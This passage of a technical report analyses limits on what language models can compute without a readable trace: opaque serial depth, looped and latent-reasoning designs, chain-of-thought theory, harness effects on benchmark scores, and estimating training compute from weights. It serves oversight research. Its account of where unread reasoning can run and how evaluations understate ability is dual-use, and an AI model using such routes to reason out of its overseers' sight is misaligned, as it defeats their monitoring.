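The calculated depth also depends on what the analyst counts as readable. Engels and colleagues studied DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts 256 tokens at once and then revises the whole draft up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the draft tokens and one vector per token. People can't read these vectors directly. If the vectors count as unreadable, the longest unread path runs through all 48 revisions and has a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

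Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by reducing each one to the tokens to which the model assigned more than 3% probability at that position. The model's benchmark scores did not drop substantially, and most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final output token at the same position or a few positions away. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, though Engels and colleagues warn that a model trained differently might use its vectors in a less readable way.

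For bounding ability, however, the larger figure is the relevant one. DiffusionGemma can solve the same problems whether or not anyone can read its vectors, and it has 48 revisions to do so. Opaque serial depth limits only how much a model can work out without leaving a readable trace.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the analyst choose the readable points, while Sheffield and colleagues set rules for them. Sheffield and colleagues require that the model first learned to produce its outputs by imitating human-understandable material. The developer also may not introduce new kinds of output, such as invented tokens with no human meaning or blends of several tokens. Finally, training may not trace errors from a later pass back through the outputs, as it does through a network's internal layers.

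The developer also isn't allowed to use ordinary tokens as a code for something else. For example, a developer could train one network to write a model's internal vectors out as English paragraphs and another to turn the paragraphs back into vectors. The paragraphs would be in English, but the model would in effect be passing vectors from one pass to the next, so Sheffield and colleagues don't count the text as readable.

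A developer knows all of this before training starts, so it can determine the depth in advance. But the measure ignores what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody can reliably predict before training whether a chain of thought will stay legible.

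### How slowly depth has grown

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

*depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)*

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the prompt length in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count of 1,954. Doubling the width adds four steps per layer and doubling the prompt adds one, so only extra layers make a large difference.

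Developers have added layers slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights that each token uses. Under standard advice on allocating training compute, that number grows with the square root of the compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Combining these figures, Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

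A high count can also overstate what a model does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually high count because each of its 61 layers runs an iterative normalising procedure twice, at 100 steps a time, which adds 12,200 steps. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses no trained weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their definition, since the procedure can't carry out any hidden reasoning.

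### Designs that lengthen the unread path

These totals assume that a model makes one trip through its layers for each readable token. Several existing and proposed designs break that assumption.

| Design | What carries unread results forward | Longest unread path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing beyond one pass | One pass |
| Looped layers | Vectors sent through the same layers again | One pass through the loop × number of loops |
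| General recurrent layers | A hidden state passed from token to token | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Continuous latent reasoning | A vector fed back in place of a token | One pass × number of reasoning steps |
| Unreadable memory | Vectors saved for later queries | No limit set by the architecture |

The weights file does not show how many times a program runs each layer, as with the repeated GPT-2 layers in the earlier example. In a September 2026 article, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model whose program runs the 22 layers in its file twice, making the calculation 44 layers deep. Its developers found that a third pass improved results too little to justify the extra computation. He also describes a model from 2025 with two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. Users can run the repeated layers 8, 32 or 64 times,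 which makes the model 36, 132 or 260 layers deep with the same weights. Some of its test scores stopped improving after about eight repeats, but its scores on mathematics and coding problems improved with more.

*Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper cited by Raschka, found that looping a model's layers barely changed how much it could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics.

Recurrent layers pass a running state from each token to the next. In the general case, the longest path through a network with 26 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens can cross 32,794 blocks instead of 26. Mamba and DeltaNet layers normally run one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can run mostly in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues assign these designs only a moderate increase in depth. They still consider Kimi-K3, a large open model that uses a DeltaNet design, somewhat concerning.

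In continuous latent reasoning, a model passes vectors between reasoning steps instead of readable tokens. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final vector back into its first layer as the next step. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method would give a depth of up to about 4.5 million. Writing some text alongside the vectors wouldn't reduce this depth, because the unread path through the vectors would remain.

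The limit on depth is loosest for a model with a memory that people can't read. Suppose a model saves vectors after one query, loads them for the next, works on them further and saves the result. Each saved item can then build on all the earlier ones, so the layers and the prompt length alone don't set a limit on the total depth. Counting the system's writes to memory would give a limit, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to be reassuring. Notes saved as ordinary text don't add depth.

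### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and outsiders can't check because the weights are secret. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would imply that Astra loops to some extent. Raschka, writing after the model's release, still called the report a rumour, though he thought it very likely true. Later, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had made a change that lets its models think for longer before each token of the chain of thought.

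In a public statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". A looped model would fit this description, and so would a model with no loops and twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so the statement only gives a range around an unknown number. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep.

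The statement also covers only the current settings. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper, pointed out that the statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him and adds a guess of three to four loops, but no published evidence supports a particular number. A bound on Astra's ability would have to cover the largest number of loops at which the model still works well.

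### What models do without a chain of thought

In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) also measured how much models can do without a chain of thought. They ran 14 models on 43 benchmarks and compared each model's success rate with the time people need for the same problems. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, had a horizon of about 3 minutes, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to just over an hour. Across successive models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days.

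*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applied most of the same tests to Astra. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Astra scored 55%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. It also solved every problem in a test that requires up to ten lookups in a row, each depending on the previous one.

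Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to locate the 50% point. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the interval had no meaningful upper end. The evaluators then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every such task and preferred to conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The objection is sound, because assumed scores can't establish an upper limit.

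### Why the measured horizon is a lower bound

Even a horizon estimated from enough real tasks would be only a lower bound on what a model can do without a chain of thought, because testers may not elicit the model's full ability. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not try hard when told to answer immediately.

Astra's results show that the testers' first attempt did not reach the model's limit. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt raised its score on competition mathematics from 77.1 by 12.4 points. The numbers contain no information about the problems, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate, while its depth stays almost the same. On a test of strategic reasoning, however, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points, so testers can't find the best prompt with a simple rule.

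At the rates above, the horizon grows about tenfold in the roughly three and a half years that depth takes to double. This is possible partly because training doesn't use all the depth a network has. In He and colleagues' experiments, small networks failed to learn single-pass methods that their layers could have carried out, so better training could find more of these methods without adding a layer. A model can also save steps by memorising results, such as the product of two numbers, instead of computing them.

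The time a person takes on a task is also a poor measure of how many sequential steps it requires. A person needs minutes to check 100 lines of code for a forbidden command because they read the lines one after another, but a transformer can compare all the lines at once and finish in a few layers.

Small increases in depth may still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on *Think Fast*, reports that among open models, a doubling of the horizon went with 1.3 times as many layers. If extra layers caused the whole effect, depth growth of 22% a year would double the horizon about every 16 months, not far from the measured doubling time of about 12 months. But deeper models usually also have more weights and better training. The post's author expresses little confidence in the figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

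### What the gap means for ruling things out

Calculated depth is measured in steps and time horizon in the minutes a task takes a human, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.5 uses nearly all of its depth or a small part of it on tasks at its three-minute time horizon.

A depth of 4,490 would rule out any task proved to need more than 4,490 sequential steps, but the available proofs establish much smaller minimums. For circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, the largest minimum depth proved for any problem solvable in polynomial time is about three times the base-2 logarithm of the input length. Gemma 3 1B's longest prompt contains about 590,000 bits, which gives a minimum of fewer than 60 steps. Each of the model's 4,490 steps can also do the work of more than one gate, because it operates on entire numbers rather than single bits.

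Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked circuit-complexity experts about this kind of argument and says they think a depth bound must be very low to be useful. He considers depths in the hundreds far too high, apparently counting layers rather than individual steps. The doubling method for A5 illustrates the problem.

Calculated depth is more useful for comparing designs. A developer could use it to show that a new model is no deeper than an older one that evaluators have studied closely, or to warn that a switch to latent reasoning would make the unread path a thousand times longer. But the new model may have learned a method that needs less depth, which this comparison wouldn't detect. To claim that a model can't plan a cyberattack within a single pass, the developer would still have to rely on the model's failures in tests.

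## Chain of thought, tools and the system around the weights

A limit on what a model can do in one pass does not limit what it can do over many passes if it can write text and read it back. Each pass then starts from the results of earlier passes, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. A bound on such a model has to include a limit on the number of tokens, and on tool use if the model has tools.

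### How writing adds computing power

Li and colleagues proved that a network can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens of chain of thought. Their network writes each gate's output as one token. The vector that marks each position in the text also encodes the type of the next gate and which earlier results it needs. Attention fetches those results, and the feed-forward step combines them to produce the next token. The network needs only a fixed number of layers, however deep the circuit is, because each written token becomes an input to the next pass.

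This construction needs a different network for each input length, since the position vectors contain the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a version in which one network handles all lengths. By writing t tokens, it can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. They also proved that a transformer that writes t tokens after a prompt of n tokens can compute only what a Turing machine could compute in roughly t² + n² steps.

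The problems a transformer can solve with a chain of thought depend on its token budget. If the budget grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length, Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem on which the chain helps. If it grows in proportion to the prompt length, a transformer can multiply elements of A5, or do any other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. If it can grow as any fixed power of the prompt length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

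The numbers inside the network don't need to be precise either. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which each weight has one of three values and the number of layers grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

Some Turing machines can run any program included in their input, so a transformer with the right weights and enough tokens could do the same. The theorems behind this claim apply to the best possible weights, whereas a trained model might lose track of the computation long before its millionth step. Nobody knows how to calculate from the weights when that will happen.

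### A bound built from a token budget

Multiplying the depth of a pass by the number of passes still limits how many sequential steps a model can perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count at most 4,490 sequential steps per pass for Gemma 3 1B, so it can perform at most about 45 million while writing 10,000 tokens.

To turn this into a bound, we need a task that requires many sequential steps. A good candidate from cryptography is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeat a billion times. If the modulus is the product of two large secret primes, cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that nobody can skip ahead. If they are right, the task takes at least a billion sequential steps, so no setting of Gemma 3 1B's weights could reliably give the answer for freshly chosen numbers within 10,000 tokens.

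Li and colleagues trained networks on a small version of this task, with moduli below 1,000. One layer was enough when the network wrote out the intermediate results, while networks that did not write them out had difficulty learning the task.

The bound on Gemma holds only if the model can't run programs. A program of a few lines would finish the billion squarings in about 17 minutes on an ordinary processor that takes a microsecond per squaring.

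### Minimum chain lengths

For some simpler tasks, researchers have proved minimum chain lengths without unproven assumptions, but they had to simplify attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position, whereas real heads blend many positions.

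Their results are below. "Proportional" means up to a constant factor that depends on the network.

| Task | Minimum chain length | Shortest known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | proportional to N | proportional to N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | proportional to N | proportional to N log N (gives all digits) |
| Median of N numbers | proportional to N | proportional to N |
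| Whether a path joins two points in a network of V points and E one-way links | proportional to E log V | proportional to E log V |

Hard attention can sometimes take account of every bit at once. For example, a single head can check whether N bits are all 1 by attending to any 0. The minimum chain length for parity therefore isn't obvious. The proof fixes some of the input bits in advance so that they attract the heads' attention. Each number inside the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c is a constant. With L layers of H heads, a chain of T tokens depends on at most about c × H × L × T of these bits, so fixing those as well determines the whole chain and the answer. If any bit is still free, flipping it changes the parity but not the answer, so the network must be wrong in one of the two cases. For the network to be right on every input, T has to grow in proportion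 to N.

Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, using chains of thought that listed the running parity. The networks still succeeded when the chain skipped steps, as long as it kept about every third one. A chain of only dots helped much less, even when it was far longer than the input.

For a real model, these minimums are too small to be useful. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the minimum chain length the proof gives is at most N/(144c) tokens. Even if c were 1, that would be 7 tokens for a string of 1,000 bits. Real attention may not need a chain at all at such lengths, since He and colleagues' small networks computed the parity of up to 256 bits in a single pass. The minimums also apply only to the worst case, so a network with a shorter chain must fail on some input but could be right on most.

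### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use a million tokens on one long chain of thought, or on a thousand shorter chains whose answers are put to a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a graph connectivity puzzle. The prompt lists the links among a set of points in random order and names a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination can be reached from the start, and the model has to say which.

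They proved that a suitable transformer can solve every such puzzle with one chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of points. If each chain has a fixed length, however, a majority vote among polynomially many of them does no better than a coin flip as the puzzles get larger. A shallow circuit can compute each short chain, and a majority gate can count the votes, so a shallow circuit can compute the whole vote too. The proof assumes that such circuits can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory.

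Mirtaheri and colleagues also analysed a simpler model of reasoning, in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. In one kind of puzzle, the route passes through a series of junctions, each offering a short path and one twice as long, with nothing to show which is which. With 1,000 junctions, a searcher that takes 2.6 times as many steps as the shortest route almost always succeeds. With 1.05 times as many, its chance of being right exceeds 50% by less than one part in 10^29, so a majority vote over any practical number of attempts would not help.

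Mirtaheri and colleagues give only informal arguments for treating a chain of thought as this kind of search, but they found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. At some lengths, making up for a slightly shorter chain required a large increase in the number of chains.

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between a problem's worst-case running time and the number of tokens models used on it. In tests of five open models on twelve standard problems, without tools, the rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.21. This suggests that an inspector could not reliably estimate the tokens a task requires from how long a conventional program takes to solve it.

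One of the models needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting 80 numbers than at some problems for which no fast general method is known. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because sorting requires a long output in which one mistake leads to others, while models can often find a shortcut for typical examples of a hard problem. Worst-case theory is therefore little help in predicting how many tokens a model needs for the cases it will meet.

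### Counting operations

Another approach is to count all of a system's operations, sequential or not. A system that can perform at most F operations can't solve a problem that needs more than F. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) uses this idea to argue that language models must fail on tasks above a certain complexity.

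Sikka and Sikka's first premise is that a transformer reading N tokens of width d performs about N² × d operations, whatever the tokens are. They measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion weights, and found that it performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every prompt of 17 tokens. Their second premise is the time hierarchy theorem, published by Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965. Under this theorem, a computer with sufficiently more time, such as n³ steps instead of n², can solve some problems that no program can solve in the shorter time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

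Both premises are broadly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem shows that some problems need n³ steps, but a task doesn't necessarily need n³ steps just because the usual method takes that many. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the school method, but faster methods have existed since 1969. The matrices also contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. By their estimate, a single pass therefore performs more operations than the school method needs.

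Their example about checking answers has a similar problem. They calculate that confirming the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about 10^17 routes. But a 1962 method finds it exactly in roughly 400 million steps, by reusing the best routes through smaller groups of cities. That is less than 1% of the operations Llama performed on 17 tokens.

The formula N² × d also doesn't show how much computation a pass takes at ordinary prompt lengths. For a 17-token prompt, n³ is less than 5,000, while Llama performs 109 billion operations. At Llama's rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, n³ exceeds the number of operations in a pass only when n is above about 80,000, and the growth in attention's computation pushes that point higher.

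Even for a problem that needs more time than the model has, the theorem shows only that every fast program fails on some inputs. A model could still be right on most inputs, or output "I can't answer" when it can't solve one.

The largest gap is that the argument counts the operations in one pass, but a model performs a pass for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal show by construction that a transformer with suitable weights can run any Turing machine program of n³ steps if it can write about n³ tokens. Sikka and Sikka briefly give two reasons to think reasoning models face the same limit. The first is that each pass still takes the same amount of computation, but this doesn't limit the total. The second is that real token budgets are far smaller than many tasks require. This is a sound basis for a bound, but it needs a specific budget and a proven minimum for the task.

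Their example of listing every string of a given length does have a proven minimum, which follows from the length of the output alone, without any complexity theory. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. Writing them all would take about 2 million tokens even at ten symbols per token, so a model limited to 100,000 tokens can't do it.

If the model can run code, it can write a short program that prints the whole list. The operations then take place on another processor, and F has to include them. Sikka and Sikka also apply their theorem to agents based on language models, but such agents often have a code interpreter. They acknowledge that developers are building systems that combine models with other software, and that several models working together can do more than one model alone.

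### The same model with two scores

The program around a model, often called a harness, determines what input the model receives, what information is kept between requests and which tools the model can use. Changing the harness can change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models.

The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with people, and 100% means completing every level about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between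 requests and condense long conversations. Astra's best score with it was 99.9%, and the run cost about $7,000 less.

The two best scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the second harness. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at full effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. ARC Prize published both sets of results on the day Astra launched. An evaluator who had taken 62.7% as the most that Astra could do would have been wrong by 37 points that same day.

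OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much memory affected the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens the model wrote to a sixth.

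The theory of chain of thought helps explain the result. Writing extends a calculation only if later passes can read what the model wrote. The harness discarded the reasoning, which split one long chain into many short ones connected by brief notes.

### Programs, memory and other models

Running code can raise scores even further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. ARC Prize has not verified that score, and the method biases it upward, because when the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result.

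NVIDIA reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from a verified score of 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) to 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system.

| Model | Score in a simple harness | Score in a fuller harness | What the fuller harness added | Source of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Kept reasoning, condensed history | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Kept reasoning, condensed history | OpenAI |
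| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% | Programs of each game's rules, second tries | Zeng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% | A complete agent system | NVIDIA |

A harness can also reduce the number of tokens a task takes. Strands Agents describes a harness it built that keeps the game's history in an outside log and retrieves only the relevant parts. This harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses, including that of Zeng and colleagues, at similar scores. An upper bound based on the number of tokens one harness needs could therefore fail when somebody writes a more efficient one.

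Retrieval also removes the storage limit, because a search tool can supply facts that the weights lack, just as the prompt supplied them to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

If a system can call other models, a bound based on one model's weights may not apply to the whole system. A very small model that passes every question to Astra and repeats the reply would score as well as Astra. Zeng and colleagues' harness used two models for its higher score of 98.98% on the public games, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 and using Claude Fable 5 for the games on which Opus did badly.

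### Conditions a bound must state

A bound on a system in use has to include several conditions besides the prompts, the token budget and the amount of further training.

| Condition to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Longest single chain, and how often the program runs each layer per token | The number of sequential steps has no limit |
| Number of chains, and how the program chooses among the answers | A rare success can become a reliable one |
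| What the harness keeps between requests | A low score may only reflect lost reasoning |
| Processor time for programs the model writes | The number of operations has no limit |
| Documents and search tools | The weights no longer limit the available facts |
| Other models that the system can call | The bound can't be lower than what those models can do |

None of these conditions appears in the weights file, and legal thresholds based on training compute leave them out. NVIDIA, for example, states one when it reports that its agent system solved 86.8% of a set of software security problems with GPT-5.5. It blocked network access and checked each run for cheating, so the system couldn't have looked up published descriptions of the flaws.

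A stated condition may not hold outside the test. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit the length of each answer and withhold a code interpreter. But a user can paste an unfinished answer into a new request, copy the model's programs and run them on their own computer, or add search results to the prompt. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the limits altogether.

An evaluator concerned about such users has to assume that they have code execution, search and every publicly available model. Limits on the network's depth, operations and stored facts then rule out very little, because the computer and the search engine supply what the network lacks. The system is also at least as capable as the best public model it can call. The evaluator can still ask whether these weights add anything to those tools, such as knowing which program to write, but can't answer that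 from any of the limits calculated from a network's size or depth.

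## Training compute: inferring it from the weights, and inferring ability from it

Limits based on a network's size and depth have to allow for the best possible weights. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to set the weights, is a better guide to a particular model's ability, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. To get an upper bound from it, an inspector has to infer the compute from the weights and then infer a limit on ability from the compute.

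### Counting the operations

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule for transformers that most later estimates use. During a forward pass, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

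The rule leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors and a part of the attention computation that is small unless the text is very long. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count.

A weights file shows how many weights a model has but not how many tokens it was trained on. The token count can be estimated with a rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), that about 20 training tokens per weight make the best use of a fixed compute budget. For Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, this gives 160 billion tokens and about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. But *UberWeb* (2026) lists 15 trillion tokens for a Llama model of this size, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 90.

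The rule of thumb fails because it is based only on the cost of training. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users may train it for much longer than the rule suggests. *UberWeb* lists token counts for other open models, and no fixed ratio of tokens to weights fits them.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
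| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | about 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | about 24,000 | 1.9 × 10^23 |

The three models with 8 billion weights differ 36-fold in training compute. The smallest model in the table used about four times as much training compute as the DatologyAI model, even though the latter has seven times as many weights.

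Researchers therefore rely on what developers have written to estimate compute, even when they have the weights. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) takes training details from model cards, code repositories and papers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose weights were public but whose token counts for each model were not. It started from the 18 trillion tokens reported for the series and assumed the same split between small and large models as in the previous generation, which gave 10.5 trillion tokens for all but the smallest model.

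An inspector can still get a rough ceiling on training compute by assuming a maximum number of training tokens. If nobody trains on more than 36 trillion, the highest figure in the table, a model needs at least 46 billion active weights to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. But this assumption comes from outside the file and will go out of date. The calculation also leaves out the text a model generates during reinforcement learning, which uses compute even when the developer discards it.

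### Spectra of weight matrices

The trained weights might show how long training lasted. Developers usually start with random weights, and a random matrix has a predictable spectrum, which is the set of eigenvalues that measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. These eigenvalues fall within a limited range at first, but training typically makes a few of them much larger.

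Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, studied hundreds of published networks without using training or test data. They fitted a power law to the large eigenvalues of each matrix, in which the number of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). They scored each network by multiplying α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue and averaging over the layers. In four families of image classifiers, with 4 to 19 models each, this score accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in reported accuracy.

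The score works less well for comparing models from different families, and Martin and colleagues advise caution there. It also ranked two OpenAI models with the same architecture in the wrong order. A lower score should mean a better model, but the original GPT scored 7.0 and GPT-2 small, which was trained on more and better data, scored 9.6. They found the problem only when they looked at the layers separately and saw that many in the older model had unusually large values of α. The power law itself is also doubtful. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied a statistical test to the dense layers of several large networks and accepted a pure power law for only one of them.

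Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, used a measure that needs only the final layer and compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues. It tracked test performance across image classifiers, Pythia language models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, and test error during training. Their derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which large language models generally don't. It also drops terms that cancel only when the models being compared were trained on the same data.

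Even a perfect measure of this kind would show a model's quality rather than its training compute. A model can be good because its developer trained it for longer, chose better text or used a better method, and the spectrum doesn't distinguish these causes.

### Predicting training length directly

In *Hyper-Representations* (2021), Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth tried to infer training length from the weights of very small networks. They trained large collections of these networks, saved copies throughout training, and then trained another network to predict a copy's properties from its weights, including the epoch, the number of times the copied network had been through its training data.

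In a collection of 100-weight networks that differed only in their random starting points, the method accounted for 97% of the variation in epoch and 90% of the variation in accuracy. When the training settings also differed, those figures fell to 17% and 84%. In a collection of networks with 4,970 weights and varied settings, they were 50% for epoch and 95% for accuracy. When training settings varied, the method therefore predicted accuracy much more reliably than training length.

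In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), Salama, Kahana and colleagues tried something similar on a realistic system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists often fine-tune it on a few pictures with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Salama and colleagues made more than 2,000 such models and used some as references. To classify a new model by dataset size, they compared the spectrum of each added matrix with those of the references, then took a vote across layers.

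| Possible numbers of training images | Correct number chosen | Average error, in images |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.48 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 41.77 |

The method works because a network overfits a small set of images faster than a large one, which leaves larger values in the added matrices. It needs the original model, along with reference models fine-tuned in a similar way. It estimates the number of images, which doesn't determine the training compute, because a developer can train on the same ten images for a hundred steps or for ten thousand.

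The main obstacle to using these methods on a large language model is the need for reference models. Training a thousand models the size of Llama 3 8B, at 7 × 10^23 FLOP each, would take 7 × 10^26 FLOP. No published study appears to have estimated a large model's total training compute from its weights alone.

Other work recovers the content of the training data rather than its amount. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions in which a developer mixed several datasets, with an average error of 0.046 for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 small, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find web documents that would have a similar effect. On a news classification task, training on those documents gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents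 and 88% for the expert benchmark. For judging a specific ability, the content of the data may be more useful than a compute figure, since the models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked biological knowledge because their training data had been filtered.

### Sensitivity to rounding

One proposed way to estimate how long a network was trained needs no reference models of the same size. Rounding a network's weights to fewer bits usually makes its predictions worse, and *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) proposes judging how fully a model has trained by how much worse they get. The study used six models from Pythia, an open series whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion weights, and the study rounded copies of them to 2, 3 and 4 bits.

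In the fitted formula, the loss from rounding the weights shrinks as the model gets larger and grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.525. The study's explanation for the growth is that the weights hardly change late in training, so rounding pushes them outside the narrow range in which they have recently moved.

An inspector would estimate the number of tokens by solving the formula for it, which magnifies errors. If something other than the number of tokens doubled the loss, the estimate would be 3.7 times too high.

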